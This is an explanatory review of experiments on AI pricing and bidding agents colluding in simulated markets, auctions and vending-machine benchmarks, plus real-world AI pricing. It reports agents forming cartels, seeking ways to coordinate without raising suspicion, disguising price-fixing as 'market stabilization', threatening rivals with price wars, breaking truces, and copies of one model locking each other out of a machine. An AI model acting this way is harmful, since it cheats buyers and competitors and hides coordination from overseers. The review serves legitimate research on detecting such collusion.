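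The agents often discussed collusion. In round 17 of the English run, one Gemini seller asked the other whether it had considered price collusion, and the two agreed to raise prices by 0.05 to 0.10 in the next round. In round 119, a seller wrote that sharing prices "could be interpreted as collusion" and asked for another way to coordinate that would not raise suspicion.

That caution may be part of the explanation. Prices took about 150 rounds to climb past the competitive level, and Neves and Bussmann attribute the delay to the agents' apparent worries about price wars and collusion. Two sellers that start low and agree on steps of a few cents will take a long time to reach 8. But each figure comes from a single run that the researchers chose as representative, so chance could account for much of the pattern. Chance could also account for the differences between prompt languages. Portuguese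 prompts led Gemini to higher prices than English prompts when the agents could not exchange messages, but to lower prices when they could, which is hard to explain as an effect of language.

How often sellers can talk might matter too. If messages work by fixing a price, sellers should get most of the benefit from one early conversation, but if they work by restoring trust after a price cut, sellers need to keep talking. The records in Jun Yeong Lee (2026), *Bertrand_AI*, could help distinguish between these explanations. The dataset comes from repeating an experiment that Lee and Hoffman published in 2025 with human participants, this time with language models as the three sellers and six frequencies of communication. In half of the groups, one seller each ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in the other half all three ran on Gemini. Each of the 12 combinations of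 frequency and model mix had 20 groups, for a total of 240 groups that each played 30 rounds.

The dataset includes every price, profit and chat message, plus a one-sentence reason for each price, but no analysis, so the question is still open. Only Gemini also played against itself, so a difference between mixed and uniform groups could come from the mixing or simply from the presence of Claude and GPT-4o.

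### Price floors by the third round

Agents reached agreement much faster in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where three to eight of them sold goods in a Bertrand market. Each had a wholesale cost of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. Agents can also divide a market this way without messages.

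When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but that is hard to judge because it does not give the price levels, and competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price, just above cost. The quick agreement on price floors is clearer evidence of collusion.

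Sharing a model and being able to send messages did not always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, Anthropic's agents talked, settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed each other at the same moment. The work is also known for sabotage between agents, which happened in a separate test that did not involve prices. Three copies of a Claude model were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and they began locking each other out of the machine.

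### Cartels among vending machines

In the experiments so far, sellers do little besides set prices. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and handles stock, orders, suppliers and fees as well as prices, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The agent is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

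Claude Opus 4.6 used those emails to form a cartel. According to the blog Claude World, it got its three rivals, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When they went along, it wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Claude model, also formed price cartels.

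Opus 4.8 did so less often, but its messages state openly the threat that tacit collusion leaves unspoken. After one agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When a rival cut its prices, Opus 4.8 told the rival to expect a price war that Opus 4.8 and its partner would outlast because they had far deeper reserves, and asked it to restore its "benchmark prices". Nobody tested whether Opus 4.8 would carry out the threat by forcing further price cuts. Andon Labs also saw it set a high price without an agreement. It priced a Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning", which looks like a high-price default.

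Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted one. Fable 5 still finished last. In 24 runs of other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

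Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. Even after adjusting for the total, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 sent emails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate. In one run Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Both models often noted that they were in a simulation. They might behave differently if they believed that real customers would pay, though I wouldn't rely on that.

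Later models made agreements and then broke them. In Arena runs with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Reece (2026). The incentive to undercut was large because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If three sellers split the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents per customer who visits the location. A seller that takes nearly all of them at $2.14 earns about 64 cents.

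TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price schemes and then broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements, including price floors and a split of the products.

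A broken truce helps buyers until the agents agree to another, but an agent can break 11 truces only if its rivals keep agreeing to new ones. It is unclear how much the truces cost customers overall. Andon Labs built the Arena to compare models, and testing how the emails affect prices would require the same agents to run the same machines without email.

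## Do agents that choose quantities divide the market between them?

Competitors can avoid a price war without settling on a common price by dividing products between them. If one firm sells only copper and its rival sells only zinc, neither can undercut the other, and each can charge what a monopolist would. Competition authorities treat an agreement to split products this way as illegal market division, and Opus 5's schemes in the vending-machine tests included such an agreement. In most experiments on market division with language models, the firms decide how much to produce, not what to charge.

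### Competing on quantity

In a Cournot market, which the French mathematician Augustin Cournot described in 1838, each firm chooses a quantity and total supply sets the price. Economists use the model for commodities such as crude oil, coal and wholesale electricity. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, used the price formula

$$p = 100-\frac{q_1+q_2}{2}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two firms' outputs. If each unit costs 40 to make, the first firm earns $(p-40)\,q_1$, which is highest when $q_1 = 60 - q_2/2$. The same rule holds for its rival, and both rules hold at once when each firm makes 40 units.

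| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (Nash) | 40 | 60 | 800 |
| Joint monopoly | 30 | 70 | 900 |
| One firm cheats on the monopoly output | 45 and 30 | 62.5 | 1,012.5 and 675 |

Even the competitive price is well above cost here, because each firm knows that extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. To collude, the firms have to produce less than they would if they were competing.

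A two-product version of this market uses the same price formula for each product. Firm 1 makes product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, while firm 2's costs are the reverse. Under competition, each firm makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, both prices are 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

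Each firm would still be tempted to return to the product it gave up. Adding 20 units of it would raise the firm's profit by 200 in that round and cut its rival's by 600. If the rival responded by competing forever, the critical discount factor would be 0.36, so even quite impatient firms could sustain the division.

### The first result

In the first version of their experiment, Lin and colleagues used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The two firms could not send each other messages. Each saw its own costs, quantities, profits and market shares, along with past prices and its notes. Each could make at most 100 units per round. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention dividing the market. The agents did not know that the game would last 50 rounds.

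Lin and colleagues measured specialisation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their mean. It is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both products and 1 for a firm that makes only one. With unequal costs, the coefficient quickly approached 1, and the agents divided the market in all ten runs. With equal costs, each firm kept making similar amounts of both products.

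In a separate price-setting game, firms could pay to lower their production costs. Only two of ten runs ended with each firm specialising in one product. In seven, one firm took over both products, and in the remaining run, both firms charged the same high price. The prompt told agents that struggled with one product to focus on the other, so even the two divided markets were partly a result of the instructions.

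A later version of the Cournot experiment covers six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Lin and colleagues report that many of them divided the market, but that only a few restricted output at buyers' expense.

### Is the division just efficiency?

Firms whose costs differ have a good reason to specialise, so some division of the market is not evidence of collusion. Under competition, each firm in this market devotes 64% of its output to the product it makes more cheaply, which gives a coefficient of 0.27. Complete specialisation would also lower production costs by 10 for every unit that moves to the cheaper producer.

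The GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents divided the market much more than competition would. They often settled on about 80 units of the cheaper product and 5 of the other, which put 94% of a firm's output in one product. But they produced far too much to profit from the division. The table shows the result if both firms choose these amounts.

| Each firm's output (cheaper product, dearer product) | Coefficient of variation | Price | Profit per firm |
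|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competitive) | 0.27 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| 60 and 0 (joint monopoly) | 1 | 70 | 1,800 |
| 80 and 5 | 0.88 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

Buyers pay 9% less than under competition, and the firms gain nothing. Each firm nearly abandons the product that costs it more to make, but this can be explained without a cartel. When a rival makes 80 units of it, a firm that cares only about current profit would make just 10, and making 5 instead lowers its profit by only 12.5 per round. It is harder to explain why each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product when making 57.5 would earn it 253 more. The agents may have put most of their capacity into whatever was cheaper to make.

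The later version provides better evidence of collusion. In one GPT-4.1 run, each firm took over one product completely, and buyers' surplus fell to 73% of its competitive level. If output was the same for both products, that implies a price of about 68.8, close to the monopoly price of 70. In another run the costs were 49 and 50, so each firm would have split its output almost evenly between the two products if they had been competing. The GPT-4.1 agents still divided the market, and a cost saving of 1 per unit is too small to explain that.

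Agents also reached high prices without dividing the market. When every unit cost 50, both agents in a typical pair in the first version kept making both products but moved towards the monopoly quantities. A regulator who looked only for specialisation would have missed that pair and flagged a pair that specialised but sold below the competitive price.

### A larger replication

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the unequal-cost market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They mainly studied a system of warnings and fines, but also ran 90 markets without it. To address the efficiency objection, they measured how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level for the same costs.

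All 90 markets exceeded it on at least one measure, and half fell into the top category, "severe" collusion. The average excess in specialisation is equivalent to firms devoting about 78% of their output to one product, compared with 64% under competition.

These categories do not take prices into account, however, so the 80-and-5 outcome would count as severe collusion even though it is cheaper for buyers than competition. The two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, and the listed "profit excess" of 26.6 appears to compare that total with the competitive profit from a single round. The firms would earn 79,829 in about 28 rounds of competition. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original experiment, the firms earned little more than half the competitive profit. The replication confirms that newer models specialise more than they would under competition, but not that they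 profit from it.

### Why don't the firms come back?

In the later version of their experiment, Lin and colleagues found that agents never returned to a product they had given up. They infer that the agents understood that returning would provoke retaliation. But an agent that writes "focus on product A" in its notes and never reconsiders would behave the same way. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could force one firm to sell 20 units of the product it gave up and see whether its rival retaliates in kind.

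Market division can also arise between programs that cannot retaliate. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, studied Q-learning sellers that charge different prices to different groups of buyers. In the main experiment, each seller receives the current buyer's group as input but not past prices, so it cannot retaliate against a rival's price cut. Each seller still monopolised some groups while competing hard for the rest, and the groups willing to pay more were more likely to be monopolised.

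Dividing buyers into more groups reduced collusion overall. This contrasts with a theory by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, in which firms that compete in several markets can find it easier to collude because they can threaten to punish cheating in all of them at once, which sellers with no memory of prices cannot do.

Yao, Chen and Zhang's *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) forced a deviation in a game with a single product. The payoffs match those of two sellers who have no costs and face a price of 15 minus their total output. Two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro started at the competitive output of 5 each. One cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75, the output that maximizes their joint profit.

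The researchers then set one agent's output to 5.625, and the other raised its own to 5. This is weak evidence of punishment, because a seller interested only in current profit would have raised its output to 4.69 anyway. The other agent's response was more revealing when the researchers cut the deviating agent's output to 2.5. The other agent returned to 3.75, although 6.25 would have earned it the most in that round, so it gave up current profit to restore cooperation. Near the end of the game, when little time remained for retaliation, an agent began to produce more again.

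The agents may have been following advice, though. Yao and colleagues print a sample cooperation prompt from a related bidding game, with instructions to signal cooperation, match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits the agent. Agents given a Cournot prompt with only the goal of maximizing total profit changed their output very slowly.

Yao and colleagues also found that cooperation broke down suddenly when the two agents' payoffs differed too much, and they attribute the cooperation to the agents' reasoning about fairness. Such reasoning could help explain the results of Lin and colleagues. Their firms had mirror-image costs, so giving each firm one product was also an even split.

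### Five firms of different sizes

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested GPT-4 agents in a single-product market with firms of unequal size. Each firm chose its output and how much to invest in lowering its unit cost. The price was a constant divided by total output, so buyers spent the same amount however little the firms produced. A cartel would therefore always gain by producing less, so there is no monopoly price to use as an upper benchmark, and results can only be compared with the competitive price of 1.

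Under competition, the five firms would have had market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. In three runs of 300 periods, the price over the last 50 periods averaged 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms produced less than they would under competition, while the smallest produced more and at least doubled its profit.

The smallest firm did not need to join any scheme. Its unit cost was 0.95, so it earned only 0.05 per unit at the competitive price and 0.17 at a price 12% higher. If its rivals cut their combined output from 950 to 840 units, it would earn the most by raising its own output from 50 to about 100.

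In a market with six firms, prices were about 8% to 20% above the competitive level, again in three runs. With two equal firms, the average price ranged from 10% to more than 80% above that level across nine runs. Prices were therefore furthest above the competitive level with the fewest firms. But as with the price-setting agents of Keppo and colleagues, five firms did not bring the price down to the competitive level.

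### Restraint or poor optimisation?

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 restricted output deliberately, not because it was bad at the task. Their best evidence comes from two-firm markets in which a simple program ran the rival. In three runs the program always produced the competitive quantity, and in three more it chose the best response to GPT-4's last output. GPT-4 reached the competitive outcome in all six runs, but in none of the nine runs against another GPT-4 agent. If the type of rival made no difference, the chance of a split this complete would be about 1 in 5,000.

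The controls were easier than they look. According to the prompt, the agent had last produced about 150 units at a price of 1, and 150 was the competitive output. The two programs were also nearly the same opponent, because the best-response program would make between 137 and 150 units if GPT-4 made between 75 and 200. The controls therefore show that GPT-4 could find the best output against a steady rival, but they do not show whether it could do so against a rival that was also experimenting.

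Two agents that experiment at the same time can mislead each other. At 150 units each, both firms earn 60. If one firm alone cuts its output to 75, its profit falls to 47.5. If both cut to 75 in the same period, each earns 97.5, and each may conclude that its own cut raised its profit. Cao and Hu's theory of shared models relies on a similar mistake. Output could then stay low without any threat or deliberate cooperation.

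The other two arguments are weaker. Deshpande and Jacobson note that the agents invested close to the best amount while producing far from the best quantity. But the best investment was almost always the maximum allowed, which is much easier to find than the best quantity. They also calculate that if both firms had switched to best responses at any point, the market would have reached the competitive outcome in about three steps (within six steps with five firms). This shows that the market was simple for a program that knew the profit formula, but GPT-4 did not know it.

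The small number of runs weakens the details more than the main finding. Prices were above the competitive level in all 15 markets where every firm was a GPT-4 agent, which is unlikely to be chance. Three runs are too few to show how large the increase typically is with five firms, or how reliably the biggest firms limit their output. Averaging over 50 periods in each run adds little evidence, because output in each period depends heavily on output in the one before.

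When Deshpande and Jacobson put the best-response program in charge of the largest of the five firms, the price fell, and when the program ran the two largest, the price was almost competitive. Part of the fall came directly from those two firms, which account for 60% of competitive output and were no longer restricting theirs. But the remaining GPT-4 firms also moved closer to their competitive output. They may have stopped cooperating because their rivals didn't cooperate, or they may have learned better because their rivals were steadier. Forcing one GPT-4 firm to raise its output for a single period, as Yao and colleagues did with Gemini, would help to distinguish these explanations. Deshpande and Jacobson leave open whether a threat or "implicit trust" kept output low.

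## Do bidding agents hold down their bids in repeated auctions?

Agents that bid in an auction collude by keeping the price down, and the auctioneer loses what they gain. Online advertising is the obvious place to look for this, because exchanges auction each ad slot in a fraction of a second and software already places the bids.

### Bidding low and taking turns

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid.

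Bidders can collude in either format by all bidding low, which economists studying algorithms call bid suppression. *Recurrent losers* (2026), a study of public procurement, explains that competition authorities use the term more narrowly, for firms that stay out of an auction or withdraw their bids. Bidders can also collude by taking turns to win, which is called bid rotation. Rotation matters most to cartels whose members cannot pay each other, because a firm that receives no share of the winner's profit has to win often enough itself to gain from colluding. The agents in these experiments cannot pay each other.

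*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) analyses a simple case in which two bidders repeatedly bid for items worth 1.00 to each of them. They can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and a coin toss settles ties. If they compete, both bid 0.95 in either format. The last column gives the critical discount factor when the punishment for cheating is permanent competition.

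| | Auctioneer receives | Each bidder earns per auction | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, either format | 0.95 | 0.025 | – |
| Both bid 0.05, first-price | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.49 |
| Both bid 0.05, second-price | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.51 |
| Taking turns, first-price | 0.10 | 0.45 | about 0.6 |
| Taking turns, second-price | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.03 |

Rotation is easy to sustain in the second-price auction. The bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95 but pays only its rival's bid of 0.05. The rival could at best tie at 0.95 and would then pay 0.95 if it won, so cheating earns almost nothing. In the first-price auction, the designated winner bids only 0.10 to keep its payment down, so the rival could take the item by bidding 0.15.

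### Q-learning bidders and the second-price puzzle

By this theory, second-price auctions should be at least as vulnerable to collusion as first-price ones. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite with Q-learning bidders. Their bidders kept one value estimate for each of the 19 bids and no record of past auctions, so they could not punish a rival or remember whose turn it was to win. Each of the 1,000 runs lasted a million auctions. Second-price auctions ended at the competitive price of 0.95, while first-price auctions brought in 0.24 on average. Each bidder earned 0.38 per first-price auction, compared with 0.025 per second-price auction.

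Bids can stay low because the bidders can return to a low bid after one of them experiments with a higher one. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction and earn 0.35 each on average. One tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing, so it tries different bids until it also settles on 0.35. Each wins half the auctions again, but at the higher price they earn only 0.325 on average. Both still estimate a higher average payoff for 0.30, so they eventually try it again. If they do so at about the same time, the low bid returns.

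In a second-price auction, a bidder whose rival bids 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to stay just above the rival's bid. The rival may then have to bid far more to start winning again, and bids drift to the top.

Banchio and Skrzypacz found that strategic simplicity does not fully explain why second-price auctions were more competitive. In these auctions, bidding the item's full value is never worse than any other bid. But when the winner paid a mixture of the two highest bids, competition became gradually more common as the second bid gained weight, even though none of these mixtures has such a simple best strategy. Second-price bidders also did not bid high merely because they had never discovered low bids. Pairs that started at 0.40 climbed back to 0.95 if they experimented enough, while first-price pairs stayed low. When the researchers made bidders' experiments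 favour lower bids, low bids appeared in second-price auctions too.

When bidders were told what bid would have won, bids rose to about 0.90, which removed most of the effect. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its advertising exchange to first-price auctions. A Q-learner can use it to update its estimates for all bids at once, as some of Asker and colleagues' sellers did for prices. After both bidders have moved from 0.30 to 0.35, each learns that 0.30 would now lose and lowers its estimate for that bid, so the pair doesn't go back.

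### Other bidding software

The advantage of second-price auctions does not hold for all bidding software. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) varied the format, the number of bidders and the algorithms' settings together. With Q-learners and a constant item value, the format made almost no difference on average. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders were contextual bandits, learning algorithms that also use information about each auction. First-price auctions earned more with budget pacing, which spreads a fixed budget over many auctions. Rawat notes that pacing systems dominate the major advertising platforms, so the Q-learning result could lead a platform to choose the wrong format.

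Low revenue can also arise without collusion. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* finds that several common learning algorithms move towards the competitive equilibrium, with no systematic bid suppression. But advertisers often judge a campaign by its return on each dollar spent, not its total profit. Suppose an item is worth 1.00, a bid of 0.50 wins 80% of the time, and a bid of 0.25 wins 40% of the time. The higher bid earns more profit on average (0.40 against 0.30), but the lower bid has the better average return (1.2 against 0.8) because the profit on each win is three times the price paid. Bidders with this goal pay less in first-price than in second-price auctions even when they compete.

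### GPT-4 in a first-price auction

In March 2024, Fish and colleagues tested two GPT-4 agents as bidders in repeated first-price auctions. The item was worth the same to both agents, and each knew its own value. The agents worked like the pricing agents. In its record of past auctions, each agent could see the winning bid when it had lost, and the bid that would have been enough to win when it had won.

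Both instruction texts again set long-run profit as the goal. One added that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the agent wins, and the other added that higher bids are more likely to win. There were 12 runs of 300 periods with each text, for 24 runs in all.

Agents reminded of lower payments earned an average of 0.115 of the item's value per auction. Agents reminded of winning earned 0.006, about what each bidder would earn if both always bid 0.99 for an item worth 1.00. A profit gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The item always sold, so the auctioneer received the value the two bidders did not keep, which was 77% with the first reminder and almost 99% with the second. Two bidders that paid almost nothing would each earn close to 0.50, so agents in the first group earned a little under a quarter of the maximum.

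These bids were low even though the agents received the feedback that had made Q-learners compete. But Fish and colleagues did not run the auctions without that feedback, so it may still have raised the bids. They also did not test a neutral text, so we can't tell whether the first reminder lowered bids, the second raised them, or both.

The result does not establish tacit collusion either. If both agents bid 0.77 for an item worth 1.00, either could bid 0.78, win every auction and nearly double its profit. The agents may have held back to avoid a bidding war, or they may simply have bid low because they were reminded in every period that low bids are cheaper, much as a seller might set high prices by default. Forcing one agent to bid higher in a single auction would have helped distinguish these explanations. Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 in 2026, but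 not the auctions.

### Later experiments

In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) had several language models decide when to accept payouts posted by a platform in repeated Dutch auctions, where they could not message each other. Collusion raises the price here because the bidders are the ones being paid. Payouts were above the competitive level when there were few bidders and fell back to it as the number of bidders grew. Some agents coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited about as patiently as the theory of repeated games predicts.

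Yao and colleagues used a different kind of auction, in which each Gemini agent received a share of a resource in proportion to its bid. In their example, the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. Under competition, both bid 0.50 and earn 0.50. If both bid 0.10, they still get half each but earn 0.90, and the seller collects 0.20 instead of 1.00. The agents cut their bids together, but their prompt asked them to cooperate. Agents bid competitively when told to consider only the current round.

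Language models sometimes bid too high. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only an estimate of that value. The winner is often the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, and may pay too much. The agents lowered their bids somewhat to allow for this, but not enough when their estimates were high. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) covers more auction formats, but its main experiments use single auctions, where bidders have no future profits to protect.

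In procurement auctions, sellers bid and the lowest bid wins, so colluding sellers bid high. The recent experiments use trial-and-error learners, not language models. Tai (2026), in *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, found that Q-learning sellers earned about three times the competitive profit, apparently by punishing rivals that undercut them. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) applied several tests for punishment to generators that learned to bid by trial and error. Two low-demand markets showed signs of tacit collusion, but even in these, part of the mark-up remained when the generators ignored future profit. A third market also had high prices but showed no sign of punishment. Its mark-up more plausibly came from grid limits that shielded some generators from competition.

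### Do language models take turns?

There is very little evidence of bid rotation by language models. The nearest example is in *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, where sellers could send each other private messages. One GPT-4o seller proposed "you set 71, I set 70", so that it would win that round and its rival the next. A Grok 4 seller proposed a similar order for three sellers. These are explicit agreements, but the post quotes the proposals without counting how often the sellers kept to them. In the double auctions of Agrawal and colleagues, messages also made sellers' asking prices more alike, which suggests a shared price level more than turn-taking.

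Without messages, rotation remains mostly a theoretical possibility, even for simpler algorithms. The bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's study had no memory, so they could not have learned to rotate. Banchio and Skrzypacz suggest that Q-learners that remember recent bids might. A language-model agent with a record of 100 auctions and its own notes has enough memory to rotate, and it could start without an agreement by letting the loser of the last auction win the next one.

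The agents in the GPT-4 auctions could have taken turns winning at a low price without this showing in the averages, because two agents that take turns earn the same as two that tie at that price. The order of the winners would be more informative. If a coin toss decided every auction, the winner would change about 150 times in 300 periods, and more than 200 changes would be very unlikely. Frequent changes would suggest turn-taking only if bids also stayed low, since winners also alternate when each loser raises its bid to win the next auction.

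### Which rules raise the bids?

Adding bidders made low bids less of a problem in most of these experiments. In Rawat's simulations without budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than any other factor, by about 11% of average revenue for Q-learners with constant values and 29% in one experiment with contextual bandits. With budget pacing, how tight the budgets were mattered more. More bidders also brought prices back to the competitive level in Tolety's auctions. But Banchio and Skrzypacz found that a third bidder made low first-price bids harder to sustain only at a discount factor of 0.99, not at 0.999.

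An outside bidder that does not adapt can also help the auctioneer. Banchio and Skrzypacz had two Q-learners bid against a rival that bid at random between 0 and 1. The Q-learners would have maximized their joint profit by bidding 0.50, but they mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65. The auctioneer gained, although the Q-learners still earned over 90% of their maximum joint profit.

Switching to second-price auctions worked for memoryless Q-learners, but it is harder to recommend for language models. Agents that remember past rounds might find it easier to take turns winning in that format. The underbidding in *Engineering Simplicity* also showed that language models don't reliably bid an item's full value in second-price auctions.

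Studies also conflict on whether giving bidders more information increases competition. Telling Q-learners the bid that would have won made them compete, but cooperation among groups of Gemini agents broke down when Yao and colleagues showed them only the total of all bids. One possible explanation is that a simple learner needs the information to discover that a higher bid would be profitable, whereas a language model may not need it for that and may instead use it to check whether its rivals are keeping their bids low. With only two bidders, the minimum bid a winner needed is essentially the rival's bid, so Google's rule lets an agent with memory detect cheating. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that more sophisticated algorithms could use the extra information to collude in this way.

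A reserve price limits the auctioneer's loss from low bids, whatever their cause. With a reserve of 0.20 in the two-bidder example, the auctioneer would receive 0.20 instead of 0.05 even if the bidders colluded perfectly. The Q-learners' first-price bids rose with the reserve but stayed well below the competitive level. A higher reserve would protect more revenue, but if the auctioneer overestimated the item's value to the bidders and set the reserve above it, the item would not sell.

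## Would the same happen in real markets?

In most of the simulations, a fixed group of sellers each offer one or two products at constant cost, and a program posts whatever price the agent chooses. Real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and managers who may overrule the software. Some of these differences should lower prices, while others could raise or lower them.

### What the simulations leave out

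High prices attract new sellers. Suppose two sellers in the logit market charge the monopoly price of 1.925, and a third arrives with an equally good product. If the first two don't react, the newcomer maximizes its profit by charging about 1.59 and earns 34.4 per period, compared with 12.0 if all three competed. If they match its price immediately, it still earns 18.6. Entry should therefore lower prices, unless the newcomer uses an agent that also charges the high price.

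Shopping agents that compare every offer would make small price differences matter more, which corresponds to a lower $\mu$ in the logit formula. Cutting $\mu$ from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.20 but the monopoly price only from 1.92 to 1.87, so these agents would help buyers a great deal if sellers compete but very little if they collude. The critical discount factor hardly moves, from 0.39 to 0.40, because a seller gains more by cheating but also loses more when punished.

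Prices should usually be lower when sellers cannot see what their rivals charge. In their market for identical goods, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full price record with one that worked from summaries. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, the market price averaged about 0.36, the most that buyers would pay. When it couldn't, the average was about 0.26, still twice the competitive level. Each figure comes from a single run. In many real markets, though, prices are as visible as in the simulations.

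Punishment should be less reliable when agents can't see changes in their rivals' costs. A rival may lower its price because its supplies got cheaper, and an agent that treats this as cheating will start a price war by mistake. For agents that price high by default, the effect of changing costs depends on how they set their prices. An agent that always charges 2.00, for example, won't adjust its price when its costs rise or fall.

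A firm with many products has more prices to coordinate with its rivals, but it can also punish them on more products. It may not be able to afford a language-model call for every price. In Bichler and colleagues' study, agents that decided only every 25 or 50 periods did charge low prices, but probably because of the data they saw, not the slower schedule.

Human approval could work in either direction, since a manager can veto an absurdly high price or a price cut that might start a war. Approval also delays punishment. If a rival takes $k$ periods to respond, the cheater keeps its extra profit for $k$ periods, and the condition for sustaining the monopoly price becomes

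$$\delta^k\ge\delta^*\approx 0.39$$

With daily prices and a five-day approval delay, firms can sustain collusion only if their discount factor $\delta$ is at least 0.83. Cheating would be worthwhile only for a firm that discounted tomorrow's profit by more than 17%, so slow approval alone is unlikely to prevent collusion.

Firms can also set price limits. A ceiling would rule out prices far above the monopoly level, like those in some GPT-5.2 sessions. A floor above the competitive price would keep prices up even if the agents would otherwise undercut each other.

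The outcome is harder to predict when firms replace their models every few months. If firms set one price a day, 300 periods last about ten months, so a firm might change models before prices settle. If prices start high and drift down, as in Keystone's experiment, each replacement could send them back up. But a new model that receives the old price record might continue from the current price.

### Where AI already helps to set prices

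The clearest example of a language model in everyday pricing is on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that suggests a price when someone lists an item. The system searches 90 days of listings for similar items and gives their descriptions and prices to a small language model, which compares them with the new item. If the model's confidence is too low, the system withholds the suggestion. Otherwise, the seller can accept it with one click or change it. According to the paper, the system serves millions of individual sellers a day.

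This model sees competing prices, but it has little else in common with the agents in the experiments. Many of its users are individuals selling a single used item, so they have little reason to reward or punish other sellers over time. Its training also rewarded suggestions close to the price the seller had chosen, rather than suggestions that earned more profit. High prices could still spread, because accepted suggestions become listings that the model uses to make later suggestions. The system uses only listings that attract many clicks, which may counteract this if buyers prefer to click on cheaper items.

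Under the new system, the share of suggested prices within 20% of the seller's own price rose from 40% to 72%. Wang and colleagues call this the static adoption rate, but it doesn't measure how many sellers took the advice. The total value of sales rose by 0.7%, and the rate at which listings led to purchases rose by 1.4%. If listings got the same number of views as before, the average sale was worth slightly less. That is only indirect evidence about prices, but it gives no sign that they rose.

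The pricing software that Delta Air Lines has tested is not a language model, although Keppo and colleagues cite Delta as another example of the shift towards language-model pricing. Its supplier, the Israeli company Fetcherr, calls it a "Large Market Model". Fetcherr's chief AI officer told Silk that it uses the same techniques as ChatGPT but learns from market and airline data instead of text (*Uri Yerushalmi of Fetcherr on how its AI tools suggest fares*). Virgin Atlantic, WestJet and other airlines use the same core system, and each can block certain price ranges.

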